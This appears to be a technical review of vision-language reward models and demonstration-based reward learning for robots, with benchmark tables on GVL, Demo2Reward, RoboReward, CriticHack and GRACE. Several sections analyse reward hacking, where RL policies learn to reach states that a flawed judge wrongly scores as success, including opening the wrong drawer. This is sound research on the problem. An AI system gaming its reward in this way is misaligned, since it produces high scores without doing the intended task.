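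### Choosing episodes and weighting actions

VOC can also test for success, on the theory that a failed episode is full of repeated and aimless movements that the model can't put in order. Ma and colleagues accepted an episode if its VOC was above 0.5. They tried this on six simulated two-armed tasks, using 1,000 episodes per task from a policy that succeeded about half the time.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
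|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, no demonstration | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GVL, one demonstration | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Asking a VLM directly whether the robot succeeded | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of accepted episodes that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful episodes that the test accepted. The demonstration raised GVL's precision from 0.71 to 0.85, while recall slipped from 0.71 to 0.70. For training a robot, the gain in precision outweighs the small loss in recall, because a wrongly accepted failure teaches the wrong behaviour, while a missed success only wastes an episode. Policies that imitated only the accepted episodes did better than policies that imitated every episode.

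The theory behind this test has a weakness, because a video of a failed attempt can be as orderly as a video of a successful one. For example, the robot may smoothly set the bowl down beside the plate.

Experiments on a real ALOHA robot used the percentages to decide which expert actions to copy most closely. Ordinary imitation gives every recorded action the same weight. These experiments instead weighted the action at step $k$ by $\exp(\tau(v_{k+1} - v_k))$, so actions followed by a large rise in estimated progress counted more, with $\tau$ setting how much more. GVL had one demonstration in its prompt. The table shows the results out of ten trials per task, and the fractions presumably reflect partial credit.

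| Task | VOC | With GVL weights | Ordinary imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 7 | 5 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 7 | 6 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 4.67 | 7 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 4 | 6 |

The weights helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. The average success rate over all seven rose from 54% to 57%, a small gain given ten trials per task. The two tasks that got worse had by far the lowest VOC, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overhead camera, which couldn't show enough detail to judge progress. Someone who wants to use GVL can therefore check its VOC on a few expert videos first and leave it out where the score is low.

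None of these experiments used the percentages as a reward for RL, where an agent would have had the chance to exploit their errors.

### What a stopwatch can't detect

Expert videos can't show whether an evaluator notices lost progress, because experts rarely lose any. For their survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues instead built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. Annotators marked each completed step, failed attempt and reversal, and a program turned these marks into a progress curve that falls when the robot undoes something. Progress fell in about 10% of the one-second intervals in which it changed.

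The researchers compared 27 evaluators and added a stopwatch as a control. The table shows some of the results. F1 combines the two preceding columns into one score, where 1 is perfect. The VOC here uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with Ma and colleagues' figures.

| Evaluator | VOC on successful episodes | Real falls detected | Reported falls that were real | F1 for falls |
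|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopwatch | 1.000 | 0% | – | 0 |
| RoboReward, trained on robot data | 0.807 | 4% | 21% | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 42% | 17% | 0.240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, frames in order | 0.891 | 20% | 69% | 0.305 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, two frames at a time | – | 38% | 29% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in order | 0.898 | 24% | 74% | 0.366 |

The stopwatch had a higher VOC than every evaluator but detected no falls. RoboReward had a higher VOC than GVL but missed nearly all the falls. GVL detected more falls, but only one in six of those it reported was real.

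The same Gemini model did better with a plain prompt than with GVL's procedure, even when the plain prompt presented the frames in their natural order. Shuffling may have compensated for a weakness in 2024 models that is less pronounced in newer ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because the plain prompts also included instructions that progress can fall and that elapsed time isn't evidence of success.

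GVL also ran without a demonstration, so the benchmark doesn't test whether one would have reduced the false alarms. Robo-Dopamine came closest to using a reference. It is a family of trained models that compare two moments of an episode with an image of the start and an image of the goal. In the single-camera test, the models received a blank goal image, which is a documented use of the newer versions. Their F1 for falls was 0.20 to 0.24, about the same as GVL's, although their VOC was much lower, at 0.32 to 0.61.

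VLMs often noticed the loss of progress when a robot dropped something. But when it put an object in the wrong place, they reported a loss hardly more often than at any other moment. A bowl set down beside the plate, for example, looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. When the camera showed none of the task, most VLMs that compared two frames at a time still reported progress.

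Judging whole episodes was easier. When Liang and colleagues picked the attempt in each task that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score, it was the most complete attempt in 85% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. RoboReward also sorted episodes well, despite missing almost every fall. These evaluators are therefore good enough to choose which recordings to keep, which was also GVL's most successful use. Providing a reward at every step is more demanding, because a robot can earn reward by waiting if the score mostly rises with elapsed time.

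### Placing one image within a demonstration

GVL's estimates depend on one another because the model sorts the frames of a whole video. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Progress-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a demonstration to judge a single image. Each of its 3,325 questions contains a demonstration, divided into steps marked with percentages, and one image from partway through the task. The demonstration is either a series of pictures or a list of written steps. The model has to estimate how much of the task is complete, or answer "N/A" if the image doesn't fit the demonstration.

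The researchers tested 14 VLMs. They also trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on 45,000 examples from other tasks. It learned to find the demonstration step closest to a given image, then estimate whether the image came before or after that step.

| Model | Error with pictures | Rank correlation with pictures | Error with text | Rank correlation with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9% | 0.89 | 23.6% | 0.56 |
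| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.0% | 0.60 | 38.9% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2% | 0.33 | 45.9% | 0.08 |
| The same 3B model after training | 13.8% | 0.90 | 21.2% | 0.64 |

Pictures worked much better than text for all four. A written step gives only the action, so the model has to work out what the earlier actions have changed, whereas a picture shows the state of the scene. In one task, the robot handles the lid of a pot in both the first and fourth steps. To tell them apart, the model must keep track of whether the pumpkin inside has already moved to a plate.

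Many models relied on visual resemblance to the demonstration. When the image and the demonstration came from different camera angles, the error of Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 16.8% to 30.9%, while GPT-5's rose only from 14.6% to 20.5%. Weaker models tended to give the same few answers, such as 0, 50 or 100%. Most models gave a percentage even when the researchers had edited the image so it no longer matched the demonstration, for example by replacing the object the robot was supposed to pick up.

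Training made the 3B model more accurate than GPT-5, but some of that advantage was specific to robots. Zhang and colleagues also collected 587 questions about people moving objects by hand. With picture demonstrations, the trained model's error was 15.5%, compared with 19.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B, a model ten times its size that had not had this training. With written demonstrations, the trained model did worse, with an error of 30.9% compared with 23.4%.

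Every question in Progress-Bench comes with a demonstration, so these results compare ways of interpreting a demonstration. They don't show how well the models would do if given only the task's name.

### Training a model to read a demonstration

That comparison comes from *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an estimator to use a reference demonstration. The estimator receives the current camera images, the position of the robot's arms, the instruction and one complete demonstration in its original order. It assigns probabilities to 201 possible levels of progress and outputs the average. As with a frozen model, its weights don't change when it is given a new task. But it was already trained on about seven hours of robot recordings, always with a reference from a different episode of the same task, which makes it closer to meta-IRL than to GVL.

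Robo-Dopamine produced the training labels from finished episodes, using each episode's last frame as the goal, rather than from $t/T$. The new estimator was trained to match those labels without seeing how the episode ended, so it can run while the robot is still working.

The researchers tested it on eight tasks that weren't in the training data and compared its estimates with progress curves drawn by people. Kendall's correlation reflects how often two curves agree on which of two moments is further along. Pearson's also depends on how much progress differs between moments.

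| Estimator on unseen tasks | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a demonstration | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Trained, with a demonstration but no markers for the order of its frames | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Trained, without a demonstration | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| RECAP, another design that uses no demonstration | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| GVL, with access to the whole episode | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| TOPReward, with access to the whole episode | 0.81 | 0.79 |

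With markers showing the order of the frames, the demonstration raised the Kendall correlation from 0.38 to 0.52. Without the markers, it did not help on unseen tasks. The estimator's lead over RECAP, a stronger baseline, was smaller, at 0.09. On tasks from the training data, the two were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.48.

The last row is a reason to be cautious about all of these numbers. TOPReward estimates progress from the probability a VLM gives to a particular word, and Macesanu and colleagues note that on their data its values rose with time, whatever the robot did. It still had the highest Kendall correlation on unseen tasks. Since this measure depends only on order, elapsed time alone would score about as well, and would easily beat the trained estimator. Even comparison with human progress labels doesn't reveal this problem if progress usually increases in the videos.

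The robot experiments are more convincing because they tested whether the progress estimate was useful. For each new task, a robot policy had a pool of ten demonstrations. At every step, the system retrieved the one-second segment whose estimated progress was closest to the robot's own, and the policy used it as an example. The alternative was to retrieve the segment that looked most similar.

In 80 trials on the eight unseen tasks, a policy without any demonstrations succeeded five times (6.2%). Retrieval by appearance raised this to 12 (15.0%), and retrieval by progress to 19 (23.8%). The estimates from the table therefore helped, though the robot still failed most of the time. The robot also did much worse when RECAP or either of two versions of another trained model replaced the estimator and the policy stayed the same. On four of the unseen tasks, it completed an average of 62.7% of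 the steps with the new estimator and at most 29.2% with the others.

Errors in the progress estimate do less harm here than they would if the estimate were used as a reward. A wrong estimate gives the policy a less helpful example for one second, and no training process reinforces behaviour that makes the estimate too high.

*VITA* (2025) adapts to new tasks by updating some of the model's weights while it scores each new video. *Yuheng* (2026) describes a model trained to read a few frames from one human or robot demonstration, each labelled with a percentage that the user sets. For example, the user could decide that gripping the bowl is worth 30%, however long the demonstrator took, and the model would apply the same scale to a different type of robot hand.

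Stronger general models may gain less from demonstrations. In a small pilot, Macesanu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control the robot directly, with five attempts per condition. On the easier of two tasks, putting a square on a peg, it succeeded once with ten demonstrations and once without any, although the demonstrations raised its average progress from 40% to 50%. On the harder task, which involved sorting, they made no difference. The researchers suspect that Astra could already work out what to do from the instruction and the scene, but struggled with fine physical control, which watching successful demonstrations didn't fix.

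## Using three demonstrations to rewrite a reward model's instruction

GVL uses its demonstration each time it scores a video, whereas Demo2Reward, a method by Gumbsch and colleagues, uses demonstrations only to improve the judge's instruction before training. The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. It receives the instruction and five frames of an episode, then answers 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't.

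### High reward without any success

To show why the wording matters, the researchers first trained a simulated robot arm using an ordinary instruction for the judge, "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg." The robot received a reward at every time step where the judge's verdict was 1. They repeated the training with five random seeds. The reward from the judge rose during training, but the true reward stayed at zero. This was reward hacking, because the robot had learned to reach states that the judge wrongly classified as success.

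On expert demonstrations of this task, the judge accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg and only 0.6% of those in which it was. RL was able to exploit even this 5.3% false-positive rate.

Evaluating the robot at every step makes the problem worse, because the robot can collect the same mistaken reward many times in one episode. Gumbsch and colleagues did this to make the effect easy to see. In their main experiments, they evaluate the robot once per episode, at the end.

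### Why false positives cost more than missed successes

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a failure and a false negative when it rejects a success. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the two in a simple setting, where a program generates many attempts and picks one that the judge accepts. Its theorem is that false positives put a hard ceiling on the results, while false negatives only slow progress towards the ceiling. With enough attempts, the chance that the chosen one is a real success approaches

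$$\frac{p\,u}{p\,u + (1-p)\,v},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $u$ is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $v$ is the share of failures that it accepts.

Suppose a robot succeeds on 5% of its attempts. If the judge accepts every success and 26.1% of failures, only 17% of the accepted attempts are real successes, and generating more attempts doesn't help. If the judge accepts 68.8% of successes and no failures, every accepted attempt is real. The robot then needs 29 attempts on average to get one accepted, compared with 20 for a perfect judge. (When $v$ is above zero, missed successes also lower the ceiling.)

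Experiments with RL support this. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) added random errors to a correct reward and found that false positives did much more damage than false negatives. A robot that gets no reward in some successful states can still learn from the others. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on VLM rewards in games often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring, and traced much of the problem to false positives.

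One way to reduce a reward model's false positives is to set a higher threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL predicted success too often when it answered "yes" or "no" directly. Counting an episode as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled episodes. Demo2Reward instead changes the reward model's instruction.

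### Searching for an instruction

The search works as follows:

1. A person marks, for every step of each demonstration, whether the task is complete.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into prefixes, which are the first step, the first two steps and so on up to the whole recording. Three demonstrations of 100 steps give 300 clips, each labelled by its last step.
3. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It proposes a new instruction.
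4. The judge classifies the clips using the new instruction, and the program keeps that instruction only if its score is higher.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 for 100 rounds.

The score is

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. A perfect instruction scores 1.01. Rejecting another 1% of the unfinished clips raises the score as much as going from accepting none of the finished clips to accepting all of them.

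Under this weighting, an instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" scores 1.00, which is better than almost any instruction that lets through a few failures. Another instruction beats it only if its false positive rate is less than a hundredth of its true positive rate. Gumbsch and colleagues report that a search rarely recovers once it has found an instruction that always produces "no".

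The method therefore runs ten searches, five with an 8-billion-parameter meta-critic and five with a 32-billion-parameter one, and keeps the highest-scoring instruction. Any instruction that accepts no unfinished clips and at least one finished clip scores above 1.00, so it beats the instructions from searches that got stuck. If all ten got stuck, the method would still return an instruction that never gives any reward.

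Each of Gumbsch and colleagues' ten searches takes about 1.5 to 4 hours, and all ten can run at the same time. With 300 clips, the searches require about 300,000 verdicts in total. The method therefore needs fewer demonstrations partly because it makes more model calls, although all of these calls come before training.

### Fewer false positives on the same demonstrations

The table shows the judge's error rates before and after the search on four simulated tasks, each with three demonstrations.

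| Task | False positives before | False positives after | True positives before | True positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

On PickPlace-Can, the judge had been accepting episodes as soon as the robot picked up the can. On Stick-Pull, it had been rejecting every episode, so the search could only make it better at recognizing success.

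These rates come from the same clips the search used to choose the instruction, so the zeros are a poor guide to the error rate on new episodes. The clips also vary much less than their number suggests, because they come from only three recordings per task.

More importantly, the clips include unfinished attempts but none that finish with the wrong result. The original PickPlace-Can instruction was to put the can into "its corresponding container", one of four. Under the new one, it is enough for the can to be in "a compartment of the container", provided the arm has let go and stopped moving. A can in the wrong compartment would apparently pass. The search could not penalise this change, because every demonstration ended with the can in the right place.

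Some of the other instructions don't describe the task accurately either. The one for Stick-Pull refers to a red stick, although the stick is blue. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording fits the way the VLM perceives the scene. Two of the three instructions for Box-Close require the robot to lift the box off the table, although the task is only to close it. Policies trained with each of the three reached similar success rates. A person can read these instructions, but correcting an obvious mistake might make the judge less accurate.

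### Policies trained with the new instructions

The next experiments tested whether the new instructions produced better policies. The researchers also trained policies on ground-truth rewards to serve as an upper bound. These rewards came from the simulator or, on the real robot, from a hand-written check.

| Tasks | Demonstrations in the search | Seeds | Result with Demo2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
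| Four MetaWorld tasks | 3 | 10 | Up to 40% higher success; close to the ceiling on one task |
| Two RoboMimic tasks | 3 | 5 | Higher success than with the original instruction on both |
| Putting a lid on a pot, real robot | 10 | 3 | About level with the ceiling; 20% higher success than with the original instruction |

MetaWorld and RoboMimic are sets of simulated tasks for robot arms. The MetaWorld tasks were hard for the learning algorithm, whose success rate peaked at about 60 to 80% even with ground-truth rewards. Demo2Reward came close to the ground-truth result on Coffee-Push, where the robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine.

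The result on NutAssembly-Square, one of the RoboMimic tasks, supports weighting false positives heavily. With the new instruction, the judge recognised only 6.7% of finished clips, down from 33.3%, but the policy trained with it did better. The judge may also recognise more successes at the end of an episode than these figures suggest, because the new instruction rules out any clip where the gripper still touches the nut, and the robot has had more time to let go by then.

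The real robot started each episode with the lid already in its gripper. The ground-truth check tested only whether the end of the arm came within a few centimetres of the right position. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one real task, and say they chose to repeat it three times instead of running several tasks once.

### GVL, RoboCLIP and RoboReward on the same tasks

The researchers also compared their reward with three other VLM-based rewards on the four MetaWorld tasks. They left those three out of the full RoboMimic experiments because training there took too much computation.

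GVL, which estimates progress from shuffled frames, solved some tasks occasionally but stayed far below the ceiling. It ran on Qwen3-VL-32B because smaller models handled its long prompts poorly, so both the model and the method differ in this comparison. The larger model probably didn't give GVL an advantage, since the plain success judge didn't improve substantially on two tasks when it used the same model. GVL also received only ten frames of the demonstration and five of the new episode, compared with 30 of each in its original tests.

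*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares videos without asking a model any questions. It uses a pretrained video model to turn a demonstration and a new episode into vectors, $z^d$ and $z^v$. The reward at the end of the episode is their dot product, $z^d \cdot z^v$, which is larger for videos that the model represents as similar. With a single demonstration, RoboCLIP scored two to three times as high as GAIL and AIRL, which also had one demonstration each but could access the exact state. However, the researchers used the true reward to pick the best saved policy, and adding more demonstrations made the results worse.

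In Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments, RoboCLIP didn't achieve meaningful success. Its raw scores for successful videos of the same task differed by a factor of up to 1,000, so the researchers had to rescale them. Similarity scores are also prone to false positives. Huang and colleagues found that the scores stayed high when an agent completed only half of an instruction or did its parts in the wrong order.

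In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 scored robot episodes. The resulting model, also called RoboReward, rates an episode from 1 to 5. Since most robot recordings show successes, they made failures by cutting videos short and by pairing videos with instructions for a different task. Without either kind of artificial failure, the 4-billion-parameter version's ratings were off by an average of 1.45 points. Adding the mismatched instructions reduced the error to 1.08, and adding the shortened videos as well reduced it to 0.85. Demo2Reward's prefixes resemble the shortened videos, but it has no equivalent of the mismatched instructions.

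Lee and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter version to train a real robot arm on two new tasks. Each result comes from 20 test trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Despite these results, RoboReward failed on the MetaWorld tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues tried three ways of scaling its scores on two of the tasks, but none led to consistent success. They suspect that training on real videos didn't prepare it for simulated ones. That may not be the whole explanation, because *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that RoboReward also struggled to tell near-successes from successes on a real robot.

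### Raw demonstrations or words

In the most direct test of a raw demonstration, Gumbsch and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter judge and added ten frames of a successful episode to its prompt. On both tasks tested, Coffee-Push and Box-Close, this led to worse policies than the original instruction with no demonstration. Asking the judge to explain its verdict or giving it the full video also made the policies worse. The researchers think the longer prompts made judging harder for the model.

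This small judge did better when demonstrations were used to write its instruction than when they were included in its prompt. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because the search tested up to 1,000 candidate instructions against labelled clips, while the prompt with the raw demonstration wasn't tuned in a similar way. The experiments also didn't include an instruction carefully written by a person, so they don't show how much of the gain requires demonstrations.

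Images can help a stronger judge. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the first frame of an episode, one later frame and a picture of the completed task. On a tap-closing test, adding that picture raised the judge's accuracy from 42% to 100%. The choice of frame also mattered. The judge recognised only 20% of successes when the robot arm was in a very different position from the expert's, but all of them when the positions were similar.

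The method therefore submits a frame for a verdict only if it closely resembles the expected ending, and it chooses the closest match. A video-generation model, fine-tuned on three to five expert videos, produces the expected ending for each episode. The method outperformed RoboReward and four other trained reward models on 12 MetaWorld tasks, although it also rewarded the robot for following the generated video. The two sets of results are compatible, because GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model and a single picture of the goal adds far less to a prompt than a whole demonstration.

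### Failures that look like success

The wording that would accept a can in the wrong compartment is worrying because a rising success rate can hide this kind of mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead. They used RoboReward and a similar trained model, Robometer. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

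| Source of the reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own success check | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The same thing happened on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the success check.

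A standard model of RL explains why both outcomes increase. If training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, the best policy gives each trajectory $\tau$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\eta},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but the average for all episodes was only 0.32, because most failures made little progress. If every episode received the average reward for its type, $\eta = 0.5$ would raise successes to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. In the actual experiment they reached 27% and 25%.

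This suggests a test that users can run before training. They label a batch of episodes from the starting policy and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the episodes it could replace. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 episodes, and the test gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies. Someone using Demo2Reward could run the test on a new instruction, but would need many more labelled episodes than the three used in the search.

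### No test against inverse reinforcement learning

Gumbsch and colleagues didn't run an IRL method on any of their tasks. Their figure of tens to hundreds of trajectories for IRL comes from earlier studies with different tasks and standards of success. Besides its pretraining, Demo2Reward starts with a written description of the task, which ordinary IRL doesn't have.

Demonstrations also helped train the robot's policy, in addition to improving the reward. Most of the simulated experiments used the algorithm from *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which first trains a policy to copy the expert. During RL, the robot compares the action this policy suggests with the one from the policy it is learning, and takes whichever has the higher estimated value. Gumbsch and colleagues used copying policies that the algorithm's developers had already trained, so although the instruction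 search used three demonstrations, the robot may have learned from more. On the real robot, they collected 20 demonstrations and used ten for the search. The algorithm there drew half of each training batch from demonstrations.

The comparison between the original and improved instructions is still fair, because the learning algorithm was the same for both. But the results don't show that a robot could learn these tasks from the judge's verdicts alone. To test the claim about sample efficiency, researchers would have to give an IRL method the same demonstrations and starting policy.

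## Reward code written from eight demonstrations, tested against adversarial imitation

Sapora and colleagues compared their method, GRACE, with established IRL methods. In GRACE, a language model writes a reward function in Python from expert demonstrations. On a set of maze puzzles, agents trained with these reward functions succeeded more often than agents trained with GAIL, even though GRACE had only eight demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. This is the most direct comparison so far, but the two methods received different inputs, and GRACE is itself a form of IRL.

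### Reward programs that need a true score

Before GRACE, language models usually wrote reward programs from a description of the goal. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) calls this "reward as code".

The best-known example, *Eureka* (2023), starts with a task description, the simulator's source code and a function that scores performance on the task. A language model writes several reward programs, and the system trains an agent on each. The system then picks the program whose agent scores best and adds a summary of that agent's training to the prompt for the next round. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's programs beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

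Eureka therefore needs a true measure of success before it can start. ICPL instead uses people's preferences between videos, and Text2Reward refines its programs with human feedback. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) recounts that researchers had derived readable reward programs from examples a year before Eureka. GRACE combines the two ideas by having a language model write the programs and using demonstrations to score them.

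### Writing and repairing a program

In the first phase, the language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward programs. It can also mark the states in each demonstration that complete the task. Those become the expert states, while the other demonstration states become negatives, along with every state from an agent that acts at random.

For the bowl task, the first program might be:

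```python
def reward(state):
    if state.bowl_on_plate:
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

Just before the end of each demonstration, the bowl is on the plate but the gripper still holds it. That state is a negative, yet the program gives it a reward of 1. In the second phase, the model receives the program, the misjudged state and its reward, and proposes a repair:

```python
def reward(state):
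    if state.bowl_on_plate and state.gripper_open:
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The second phase runs as an evolutionary search. In each generation, the search draws 20 programs from its current population, favouring those with higher fitness, and the model rewrites each one. The fittest programs survive into the next generation, for 100 generations in total. Fitness is the AIRL loss,

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}\left[\log D_r(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}\left[\log\left(1 - D_r(s)\right)\right], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

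where $S_e$ holds the expert states and $S_n$ the negatives. The program $r$ takes the place of AIRL's neural network.

This formula can penalise false positives heavily. One of the maze programs in the paper gives a reward of 100 for success. If a similar program gave 0 to everything else and $\pi(a \mid s)$ were 0.5, accepting a single failure among 200 negatives would lower the fitness by 0.50, while rejecting every success would lower it by only 0.41. Demo2Reward's score has a similar bias, though Gumbsch and colleagues chose theirs deliberately.

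In the third phase, an agent trains on the best program for a limited number of steps, and everything it does is added to the negative examples. For example, the agent might learn to put the bowl on the plate upside down. No expert would do this and a random agent hardly ever could, so the earlier examples gave no evidence that it is wrong. The next repair can require the bowl to be upright.

The drawback is that a skilled agent's real successes are also treated as negative examples. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Sapora and colleagues had the language model look for successes among the agent's attempts. They warned that a failure wrongly labelled as a success could break the reward.

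Some of the repairs show what the model learned from the trajectories. The mazes store colours as numbers, and an early program had the wrong number for yellow. Ten iterations later, the search had corrected the number and added support for boxes, which the early program ignored. A comment in the repaired code attributes the number for grey to a trajectory. Another program at first accepted any position next to the target but later required the agent to face it. The trajectories seem to have supplied details that the model couldn't guess, while pretraining supplied concepts such as distance and facing an object.

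### Eight demonstrations against 2,000

In BabyAI, an agent moves around a grid of rooms and follows instructions such as going to a red ball. Sapora and colleagues used 20 tasks, including three they invented. A solver program produced all the demonstrations, so they took no human time. GRACE used eight expert and eight random trajectories per task and skipped the third phase. Its language model was GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026.

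The table shows success rates after 10 million training steps. The averages cover all 20 tasks, each with its own reward. In the multi-task test, one reward function had to cover many tasks.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Average of the 20 separate tasks | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
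| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pickup | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE matched or beat GAIL on every task. It led by 61 percentage points in the multi-task test and by an average of 24 points on the separate tasks, several of which GAIL solved completely.

On some tasks, including OpenDoorLoc, GRACE also did better than training on the true reward, so the true-reward column is not an upper limit. This is possible because the true reward arrives only when the agent succeeds, whereas a program can give partial credit for progress.

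Sapora and colleagues invented the three new tasks because GPT-4o may have seen the public ones during pretraining. Two of them, PlaceBetween and SortColors, are weak tests of the reward code because agents rarely or never succeeded at them even with the true reward.

In OpenMatchingDoor, the agent has to open whichever of several doors matches the colour of the key in the room. Agents trained on the true reward reached a success rate of 0.79, but those trained on GRACE's reward reached only 0.35, the largest shortfall on any of the 20 tasks. This fits the suspicion that familiarity helped on the public tasks, although one task can't establish that. The matching rule is also harder to infer than most of the other goals, because the instruction doesn't name a colour.

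### From one demonstration to eight

The researchers also varied the number of trajectories and tested the resulting programs on trajectories that the search hadn't used. An accuracy of 1.00 means the program scored every expert state above every negative one. The table gives the accuracy over all 20 tasks.

| Random trajectories | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
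|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Demonstrations mattered much more than random trajectories. With eight random trajectories, going from one demonstration to eight raised accuracy from 0.59 to 1.00. With eight demonstrations, going from one random trajectory to eight raised it only from 0.95 to 1.00. A single demonstration was usually not enough, so GPT-4o's prior didn't make the demonstrations redundant. The two scores of 0.46 would be no better than chance if the test were balanced.

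These figures measure how well a program classifies recorded states, which is easier than training an agent. Accuracy reached 1.00 on every task, including OpenMatchingDoor, where the trained agents mostly failed. The negatives in the test came from a random agent, as in the search. A random agent seldom comes close to success, so a program can pass the test even if it would mistake a near-success for a success.

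Sapora and colleagues describe two mistakes of this kind. On a task that requires opening two doors in a set order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. On SortColors, where the agent has to swap two balls between rooms, the program sometimes checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, not where it dropped them. The researchers say a relevant negative trajectory would easily fix these errors, but someone must first notice them or run the training that exposes them.

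A correct program can also be hard to learn from. On the two-door task, agents trained on an early program got stuck partway. The researchers then showed the language model complete demonstrations with the reward at each step, and asked it to make the reward rise steadily towards the end. After a few rounds, agents solved the task. The researchers use this step when a program classifies the recordings well but the agent performs poorly. Recognising poor performance requires a check other than the learned reward, such as a person watching the agent, and the count of eight demonstrations does not include this check.

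### Walking robots and a missing number

MuJoCo's simulated robots allow a closer comparison because their states are lists of numbers, so GAIL doesn't have to work from images. GRACE used all three phases and added the agent's own trajectories ten times. The table shows average returns over five seeds. The column for GAIL with ten demonstrations is in Sapora and colleagues' January 2026 preprint but not in the conference version.

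| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2212 | 2675 | 6239 | 6455 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 2143 | 2072 | 5707 | 5809 |
| GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2106 | 2229 | 6085 | 5921 |
| GAIL, 10 demonstrations | 1902 | 790 | 3871 | 4772 |
| GAIL, 200 demonstrations | 2056 | 1982 | 5521 | 6521 |
| AIRL, 200 demonstrations | 2028 | 2108 | 4308 | 6512 |

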